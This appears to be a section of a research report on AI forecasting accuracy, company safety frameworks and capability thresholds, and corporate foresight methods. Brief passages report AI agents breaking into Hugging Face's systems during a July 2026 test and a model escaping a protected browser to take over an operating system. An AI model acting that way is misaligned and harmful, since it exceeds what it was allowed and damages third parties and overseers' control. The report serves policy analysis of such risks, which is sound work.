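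A good measure is much harder to forecast when it has little history. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts from Hypermind for several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9 per cent on MATH, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 per cent, a gain more than seven times what they expected. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, forecasting 57.1 per cent when the actual score was 67.5. Steinhardt's review, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, reports that they overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, where they expected 70.4 per cent and the best system scored 66.1.

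The largest check so far covers a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics were asked 172 questions. Of these, 38 now have answers, including four about what AI systems achieved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the results that occurred. The Brier scores in brackets are calculated by treating each result as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

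| AI result that occurred | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% (0.62) | 9.3% (0.82) |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% (0.56) | 7.2% (0.86) |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% (0.32) | 20.1% (0.64) |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% (0.84) | 2.3% (0.95) |

Both groups would have done better on all four by answering 50 per cent. All four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the specialists' figures would imply about a one in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about one in 32,000.

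Superforecasters were less accurate than specialists on AI questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared individual forecasters with two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The typical participant did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

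Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with the risks that participants expected by 2100. A government therefore can't decide whose date for AGI to believe by looking up who did best in 2025.

Some forecasters were close over a shorter period. In the winter of 2024–25, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

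| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
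| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24 per cent, and the organisers updated the figures they showed respondents a few weeks after the survey opened. The revenue figure, by contrast, was out of date from the start because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that correcting it and applying the fastest growth that respondents commonly mentioned would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low.

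Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent on every question. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

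Most of these respondents were early in their careers and already expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030. They did about as well on the survey as those who expected such machines later. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

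### Scores that can only go up

Some forecasts for 2026 already look too low, though the evidence against them is weaker than it seems. In the panel survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80 per cent task horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

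The survey had told respondents that the current figure was 1.5 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours just over eight months later implies a doubling about every seven months, which matched METR's long-run average but was much slower than the pace since 2024. If they had assumed a doubling every four months, they would have forecast about 6.4 hours. They may have doubted that the faster pace would last, or stayed close to the figure the survey gave them.

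The second case is LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The forecast for 2026 was a score of 14 per cent, and a model has already reached 33 per cent. The higher score may come from an easier set of problems, in which case part of the gap does not reflect progress.

An early check of this kind can also reveal errors in only one direction. The best score so far can't fall, so the May figures could show that a forecast for December was too low, but not that it was too high. The only errors in a collection of such interim results will be underestimates, even if half of the forecasts turn out to be too high by the end of the year.

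### Grading AI 2027

Events can lag behind a dated scenario as well as overtake it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project team behind the AI 2027 scenario, compared the scenario's first year with what happened. It estimated that reality was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so events that take a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months. By July 2026 the team put the pace nearer to 75 per cent.

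The figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project grouped 15 numerical predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. The mean of the individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The team prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative than AI's abilities. That is a fair reason, but the team was grading its own work, and an outsider might prefer to quote the whole range.

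Some of the individual grades are also debatable. METR's task horizon grew at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the story, but at only 66 per cent of the pace shown on the team's published graph, where the line contained an error. The team's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research scored very badly. One team member explains in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their view of how much AI was already helping at the start, and less because growth had been slow since then.

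The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The story's forecast was 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion. The story put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team now thinks the real gap was two months at most.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. A pace of 65 per cent therefore mainly shows that one forecaster's median was too early, not that the team thought slower progress was unlikely. The team lengthened its forecasts during 2025, then shortened them again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather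 lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

People took AI 2027 seriously partly because of the success of a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got almost everything right, and lists the exceptions. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a surge in AI propaganda that did not happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write AI 2027, so his review is not independent. There is also a selection effect, because many people published guesses about AI in 2021 and readers went back to the one that had worked.

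### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

Benchmark scores give a good deal of support to the common claim that forecasters always underestimate AI. Across the tournament's four AI results and the survey's five benchmarks, the outcome was better than the typical forecast in eight of nine cases, although in two of those eight only very slightly.

The ninth case, SWE-bench Verified, is a weak counterexample. OpenAI's audit later found faulty tests that might have limited a model that solved every problem honestly to about 84 per cent, below the forecast of 88. Forecasters may therefore have predicted programming ability correctly but overestimated the score that the test allowed. Epoch AI, writing before the audit, doubted that faulty problems explained the result and noted that models had collectively solved 87 per cent of the problems, though they may have solved some of these by recalling memorised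 answers.

The size of the errors exaggerates the bias toward underestimating progress. When the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent, a forecast of 12.7 could be too high by at most 5.8 points, since the record would not fall, but too low by as much as 87. New benchmarks usually start with low scores because their designers want them to be hard, so forecasts for them can be too low by much more than they can be too high.

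Questions that ask for a date can also mislead when only some of the milestones have arrived. Suppose that forecasters in 2022 gave ten milestones a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 and a 20 per cent chance by 2026, and that these probabilities were exactly right. By 2026, about two of the ten would have arrived, both at least six years before the median date. Anyone who ignored the eight open questions would conclude that the forecasters' dates had been much too late every time. This problem affects the Olympiad result, which came from a question about dates, but not questions about a score on a fixed day.

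The claim also fits some periods much better than others. RAND's 1964 panel predicted intelligent machines decades too early, and AI 2027 was too early on most of its quantitative predictions for 2025. Some bold forecasts have not yet reached their target dates. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6 per cent. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic's forecast will count as an overestimate, but only once that date has passed.

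The pattern also varies by type of question. Forecasters underestimated revenue and the results of most tests, but overestimated public concern and propaganda, which depend on how people respond to AI. In the 2022 tournament, the same people were far too hopeful about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, which needs large plants and paying customers, so they had no general habit of underestimating progress. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

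The ministry's milestone of one-month projects is similar to a benchmark, so the record since 2021 is a reason to take the early end of the panel's range seriously. The price of such an agent, the ministry's other question, depends on what companies choose to sell. Nobody has scored enough forecasts of that kind to say which way the panel is likely to be wrong, so the team would do better to widen the range at both ends than to move the date.

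## What AI companies do to anticipate their own systems

An AI company can test a model months before outside forecasters know it exists, and it knows how much computing power it plans to use for the next one. It should therefore be able to anticipate its own systems better than the participants in the panels and surveys described so far. Companies' published work on this includes predictions based on small training runs, as well as safety frameworks, goals with target dates and the work of a few foresight staff.

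### Predicting a large model from small ones

A language model learns by guessing the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it guesses. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as a company uses more computing power for training:

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here C is the amount of computing power. Researchers find a, b and c by training several small models and fitting a curve to their losses. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the company used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If b is 0.1, c is 1.5 and a small model has a loss of 2.5, the reducible part of its loss is 1.0. With 10,000 times as much computing power, that part shrinks to about 0.4, so the predicted loss is about 1.9.

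According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a law of this form shortly after GPT-4's training began to predict the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code. OpenAI based the prediction on small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and it was accurate.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test, because nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model can write a working program. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall smoothly as computing power grew. For a problem that a model solves in 10 per cent of its attempts, this value is 2.3. Halving it raises the pass rate to 32 per cent and halving it again raises the rate to 56 per cent, so a smooth trend can look like a sudden jump to someone who sees only the test scores.

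OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's programming performance mostly held, but they left out the 15 hardest problems. The method cannot handle a problem that the small models never solve, because it extrapolates the logarithm of their success rate, and zero has no logarithm. This is a serious limitation for safety, since the most worrying skills are often ones that smaller models lack entirely. The GPT-4 technical report also describes a task, judging whether a past bet had been wise, on which models had been getting worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

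*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale. It found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases, and small changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. A company can therefore predict some skills from small models, but it needs evidence for each skill, because an accurate forecast of loss does not guarantee an accurate forecast of task performance.

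OpenAI still considers loss useful for tracking progress. In late 2026 it proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, to how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is another way to express loss, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. OpenAI also published the trend for its own models, but it calculated the values on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

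According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness matters more for forecasting, because even a perfect prediction of a model's perplexity could give no warning of a dangerous skill the model gains by learning to reason for longer.

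### Capability levels in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

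| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Five critical levels covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, plus two lower "tracked" levels |
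| Forecast or test | Mostly tests and judgement, but expected progress can count towards the research threshold | Mostly tests; mentions forecasts without giving a method | Tests, with alerts that depend on how far models may advance before the next assessment |
| Built-in warning | No fixed margin; risk reports every three to six months | The High level comes before Critical | An alert threshold before each critical level, with no published margin |

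All three rely mainly on testing models that already exist. Anthropic's policy refers to the future most clearly in its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

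Anthropic explains that doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) by nine in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81. This definition is much more precise than "AI can do research", but progress is still hard to measure against it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, described earlier, is too uncertain to establish whether the rate has doubled. It also compares the pace of progress with the pace a year earlier, whereas the policy's baseline is the pace without significant help from AI.

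Anthropic's original policy was meant to provide a more definite warning. Its tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model could grow to six times the scale without crossing a threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. Anthropic (2026) records that the company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal at the time, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

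A fixed buffer also gives less warning when progress speeds up. A sixfold buffer lasts about ten months if effective computing power grows ninefold a year, but about five months if it grows 81-fold a year.

The current policy instead requires regular risk reports, and a separate analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These deadlines help outsiders learn what the company has found, but they start after the capability exists. Anthropic has sometimes acted before it was certain, as it did in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage.

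Google's framework comes closest to requiring a forecast. Its alerts should go off early enough that a model does not reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so Google has to estimate the pace of progress to set them. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 per cent on a test. If scores could rise by 15 points between assessments, the alert has to be set at 65 per cent or lower. If they could rise by 25 points, it has to be set at 55 per cent or lower.

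Google says it may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress makes the safety buffer inadequate. It may also update an alert after a model sets it off, if the model is still far from the critical level. Updating the alert is sensible after a false alarm, but it could also hide a real one. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened unless Google publishes the old and new thresholds and its reasons for the change.

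Companies also revise the levels. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Google's framework is on its fourth version since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind. Revisions can correct mistakes, but a forecast that "Anthropic will cross its research threshold by 2028" needs to name the version of the policy, just as a forecast about a benchmark needs to name the version of the benchmark.

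### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's framework for warning of dangerous capabilities defines a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

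| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | Days since the first High model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | It would treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution | 0 |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical | 183 |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | 208 |

OpenAI's August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), says that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from "the past few days." The announcement does not mention an earlier internal forecast, though OpenAI may have had one. OpenAI gave more notice in biology, setting out its plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level.

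By 7 August, before it was certain about Astra, OpenAI was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had another reason for caution. During a cybersecurity test in July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and held back a large training run until 28 August.

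A test can also stop being useful just when a company needs it. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how much further a model's ability goes, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

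In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. These results are serious, but the definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have chosen to be cautious. Either way, people had to judge whether the threshold had been crossed, which the framework allows by treating test scores as one part of a broader judgement.

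Seven months passed between the first High model and the first Critical one. The High level does not come with an estimate of when Critical will follow, so OpenAI did not know in February that it had seven months to prepare. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, after it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

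This is a bigger problem at Critical than at High because the safeguards are needed earlier. At High, safeguards against misuse have to be ready before release, so OpenAI can test a finished model and delay its launch if necessary. At Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate ones. A test of a nearly finished model would come too late, so OpenAI would need a forecast or warning signs in a much earlier version of the model.

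OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage of development or deployment. The review gives staff more chances to notice a capability early, though OpenAI accepts that the new requirements slow its releases. It does not establish how long the company has before its models reach the next level of capability.

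### Goals and indices that companies score themselves

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines the intern in *Research acceleration* as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

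This is a useful report of progress but a weak milestone, because people could disagree about what counts as "well-defined" or how much human direction is too much, and OpenAI judged its own system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. That may be normal for an intern, but an employer deciding whether to hire fewer researchers would want to know how much time the interventions took.

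A goal with a date is also different from a forecast, since OpenAI could have reason to aim for 2028 whether it thought its chance of success was 30 per cent or 80 per cent. The goal is still useful for planning. In the company's own framework, one sign of the Critical level of self-improvement is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and an automated researcher could come close to that. If OpenAI takes March 2028 seriously, it should have safeguards for Critical self-improvement ready by then, or be prepared to halt.

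OpenAI calls the framework's other sign of Critical self-improvement a lagging indicator. It is met when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could have three new generations of models before it confirmed that the threshold had been met.

The leading indicator should give more warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework does not define a superhuman research scientist. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the published safety assessment of GPT-5.5. An outside evaluator would be especially useful for this category because the framework's wording leaves so much to judgement.

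Anthropic publishes a running measure called the R&D Automation Index. According to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If newer models rate the same work differently from older ones, part of the rise could come from that difference. Having people rate a random sample of the work would help check for this.

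Outsiders would find it hard to measure how far AI has automated AI companies' research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the leading companies are best placed to track this, though competition and the fear of regulation may discourage them from sharing the results. It suggests reassessing plans if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's index may not measure the same thing, but a straight line through its two values would reach 50 per cent around February 2027. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they are enough to justify deciding now what the company would do at 50 per cent.

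Anthropic also sets goals for its safeguards and promises to grade its progress publicly. In April 2026 it reported meeting two of these goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Goals like these are easier to verify than a capability, but finishing a report on safeguards is not evidence that the safeguards will be strong enough for the next model.

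### Foresight staff

Google DeepMind employs a Head of Strategic Foresight, Ankur Vora, and a Strategic Foresight Manager, Zoë Brammer. Vora focuses on "building collective preparedness for advanced AI systems", according to Foresight Institute's *Ankur Vora*. SXSW London's speaker profile *Zoë Brammer* describes her work as turning research into ways for decision-makers to anticipate and prepare for the long-term effects of advanced AI. Foresight Institute's profile, also titled *Zoë Brammer*, gives her focus as the future of AI for science.

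Their public work seems aimed largely at people outside the company. They wrote with Anine Andresen and Shahar Avin in *Science 2030* about designing role-playing games for AI governance. Policymakers can learn from such a game how others might respond to a new system, but not when the system will arrive.

Job advertisements copied by Hirebase suggest that Google DeepMind also uses foresight for its own decisions. One is for someone to model complex scenarios and trade-offs for senior executives who decide how to use the company's computing power. Another is for an analyst to study other companies' large models and inform Google's investments and technical plans. Both roles have a clear client and a real decision to inform, which many public exercises lack. However, the results are probably confidential, and an advertisement shows only what the company wanted someone to do.

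The nearest equivalent at OpenAI may be the preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders would learn more from knowing who is now responsible for estimating when the next capability level will arrive than from knowing what the team is called.

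### Which stages are missing

Companies carry out many of the eight stages of a foresight exercise, but in separate practices that may not inform one another.

| Practice | Stages with public evidence | Stages missing or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from small models | Scope, data gathering, and synthesis through a fitted curve | What the company would do if the curve predicted a dangerous skill |
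| Safety frameworks | Purpose, scope, data gathering, links to decisions, and renewal | A planning horizon, and expert elicitation of when a model will reach each level |
| Goals and indices | A defined subject and, for goals, a date; some measured results | Probabilities, independent scoring, and decisions tied to particular values |
| Foresight staff | Purpose, and some work with role-play and scenarios | Forecasts, effects on company decisions, and reviews of accuracy |

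Expert elicitation is the most obvious gap in the frameworks. All three companies consult experts about what a model can do or how to manage its risks, but none of the frameworks sets out a procedure for asking experts how likely a future model is to reach a given level by a given date, or for scoring their answers. Companies may do this privately. If so, they could publish the forecasts after the dates have passed, when competitors would gain little from them.

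OpenAI could have run a small exercise of this kind in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High. It might have asked ten of its engineers, five outside security specialists and five experienced forecasters for the probability that one of its models would reach Critical by June, September and December. It would also have needed to estimate how long the safeguards would take to build. If they took nine months, as in the earlier example of a safety team, safeguards started on the day of the High announcement would have been ready two months too late for a model that reached Critical in September.

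## What changes when companies use methods made for governments

An AI company forecasting when AI agents will complete one-month projects partly determines the answer by choosing which models to train, whereas a labour ministry has almost no influence on it. Foresight teams in and around government follow several rules that suit a ministry but could lead a company to plan badly. AI companies publish so little about their internal planning that outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened, so much of the case against copying these rules rests on inference.

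### Leaving out the client's own decisions

The Government Office for Science left UK government action out of its scenarios for 2030. If a scenario already included a national retraining programme, a ministry couldn't use it to find out what such a programme would change. Once the scenarios are written, the Office asks officials whether their proposal would make some of them more likely. It also recommends backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

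If forecasters leave out an AI company's own decisions, they omit one of the main causes of what the company wants to forecast. Suppose a company plans a very large training run, and its forecasters see a 40 per cent chance that the resulting model will cross a dangerous threshold by June. If executives treat that figure as outside their control, they can only decide how quickly to build safeguards. But they could also start with a smaller run, for which the forecasters might put the chance at 10 per cent. Executives need both figures to see how much risk the larger run adds.

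A company's safeguards have to fit its own models, which depend on its own choices, even if a rival will build the dangerous model anyway, as an executive might object. The panel could also check that objection by forecasting what rivals will do if the company waits. If the rivals' expected dates barely change, that would support the executive's view.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a large training run until 28 August 2026 shows that companies can choose to delay training, but not how much the delay changed what OpenAI's models could do.

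### Withholding probabilities

Neither the UK scenarios nor CFG's include probabilities. A company needs at least rough probabilities to decide when to start work on safeguards.

Suppose building safeguards early would cost a company $20 million, and it would lose $300 million in repairs and legal claims if a model became dangerous before they were ready. As with the ministry's redesigned course, the company only needs to know whether the chance of that loss is above a threshold, here 20/300, or about 7 per cent. It can't work out from five scenarios without probabilities whether the chance is 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

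A possible alternative to the calculation is the rule in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which advises governments to base security policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines because being caught unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. This is a sensible default, but someone still has to decide which timelines are plausible. A team that includes a date with a 10 per cent chance and ignores one with a 3 per cent chance has made a judgement about probability without writing it down. RAND also warns that, taken to extremes, this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

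The 7 per cent threshold is based only on the company's own losses. If the dangerous model would also cost other people $1.7 billion, the total loss is $2 billion and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. A company that ignored those losses would start too late even if its forecasts were perfect. Adding probabilities would therefore improve the method but would not make the company's interests match the public's.

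### Publishing the results

The UK scenarios are public so that departments can plan from the same assumptions. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops, and 16 outside experts gave advice or reviewed the work. Publication also lets outside readers find mistakes, such as the contradiction between the CFG rule's printed formula and its explanation.

An AI company has good reasons not to publish a detailed forecast of its next model, which would reveal to rivals what it was building and might show thieves what was worth stealing. But secrecy makes the company's claims hard to check. RAND's researchers point out that the best evidence of how far AI is automating AI research, such as productivity figures and records of code changes, belongs to the companies. Outsiders rely largely on reports from the companies' own researchers, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution.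 Mistakes in private forecasts probably also last longer, though nobody outside the companies can measure this.

Privacy can make forecasts more honest, since an engineer may be more willing to call a launch date unsafe in a private memo. Publishing forecasts only after their dates have passed would keep this advantage, but the company would have to give all of them, sealed, to an outside body in advance. Otherwise, it could publish only the forecasts of its most successful team, which may have been right by chance. If ten teams each answered three yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there would be a 74 per cent chance that at least one team got all three right (1 − (7/8)¹⁰).

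### Taking months over it

CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It shared a first draft in September and held structured feedback sessions in November, then kept revising as more experts responded. The Government Office for Science took even longer to release the first UK set, which it made in 2023 and published in April 2025, at least 15 months later.

CFG's project lasted about five times as long as the median time a leading AI model now stays on top. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, for about a year after March 2023. The lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

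However, a new leader doesn't necessarily make a scenario out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about seven weeks later. The two models score 161.3 and 161.0 in Epoch AI's table, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The Government Office for Science therefore had good reason to describe outcomes in 2030 rather than individual models.

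GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and its range of uncertainty does not overlap with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, so the change over eight months is more than noise. CFG says that one or two months can substantially change the expected course of AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an important model after CFG's main feedback sessions, so CFG had to include it without a structured review by outside experts.

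A ministry planning for graduates in 2031 can wait eight months for results, but a company might release the model it was asking about before the results arrived. It would be better for the company to keep the same scenarios for a year and have a small group update the probabilities every month than to rush the whole exercise, which would cut the consultation that finds mistakes. The group would need to resist changing its forecasts whenever a new model took the lead on a benchmark by a fraction of a point.

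### Keeping interested parties out

CFG invited experts from universities, civil society and government, but excluded people with direct industry affiliations to protect its independence from commercial interests. The Government Office for Science, by contrast, included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM among its outside advisers and reviewers. CFG's rule can't work inside a company, because every employee has an interest in how the company does.

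A company's financial interest can bias its forecasts in either direction. The company could predict profitable abilities too early, because an early date may attract investors, and dangerous abilities too late, because an early date may delay a launch. This is an inference, but conflicts of interest in AI model testing are well documented.

RAND's researchers describe how OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but it made o3's score harder to trust. The researchers also describe how Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to the LM Arena leaderboard that was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the model it released.

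Such cases support RAND's call for independent forecasting institutions. RAND wants forecasting spread across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it continues even if one loses interest or funding. The case for using company insiders is that they see new models first and know which experiments failed. RAND partly agrees, at least about tracking the automation of AI research.

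Both arguments can be right if insiders and outsiders do different jobs. Insiders could supply the data and make forecasts, while outsiders write the questions, add their own forecasters and score everyone. Insiders could still withhold an awkward result, so outsiders would need the right to ask for the underlying records.

Independence from companies doesn't guarantee independent thinking either. RAND warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. CFG's expert group included Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The language models that drafted much of RAND's report came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

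### Companies already had their own tradition

Corporate and military foresight partly share their origins, so companies did not only borrow the practice from governments. In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) trace corporate foresight back to the late 1940s. They credit its growth in the 1950s particularly to the French school of *La Prospective*, led by Gaston Berger, and to Herman Kahn's work at RAND. Companies including Cisco, Daimler, Deutsche Bank and Siemens later set up foresight units.

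The best-known corporate example is the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners, including Pierre Wack, wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries limited supply and prices rose sharply, as happened from October 1973. In two 1985 articles for *Harvard Business Review*, Wack wrote that the first scenarios had little effect because they only set out uncertainties managers already knew about. He said the later ones separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open, and tried to change the assumptions behind managers' decisions. Wack was describing his own work, and nobody can observe how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

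Shell's approach also usually left out probabilities, so this practice is not unique to governments. Company methods have also influenced policy work. CFG, which writes for policymakers, used Shell's 2025 energy scenarios as one of its models because they combine engaging stories with numerical modelling.

Corporate foresight has a different purpose. Rohrbeck and Kum define it as practices that help a firm reach a superior position in future markets. They divide it into perceiving (noticing change), prospecting (working out what it means and what to do) and probing (trying something out, for example with a prototype or a customer test). Probing makes the client's own actions part of the exercise, which the UK scenarios deliberately avoid. An AI company could probe with a small training run or a limited release. It would have to be more careful than a food company testing a new flavour, because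 the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

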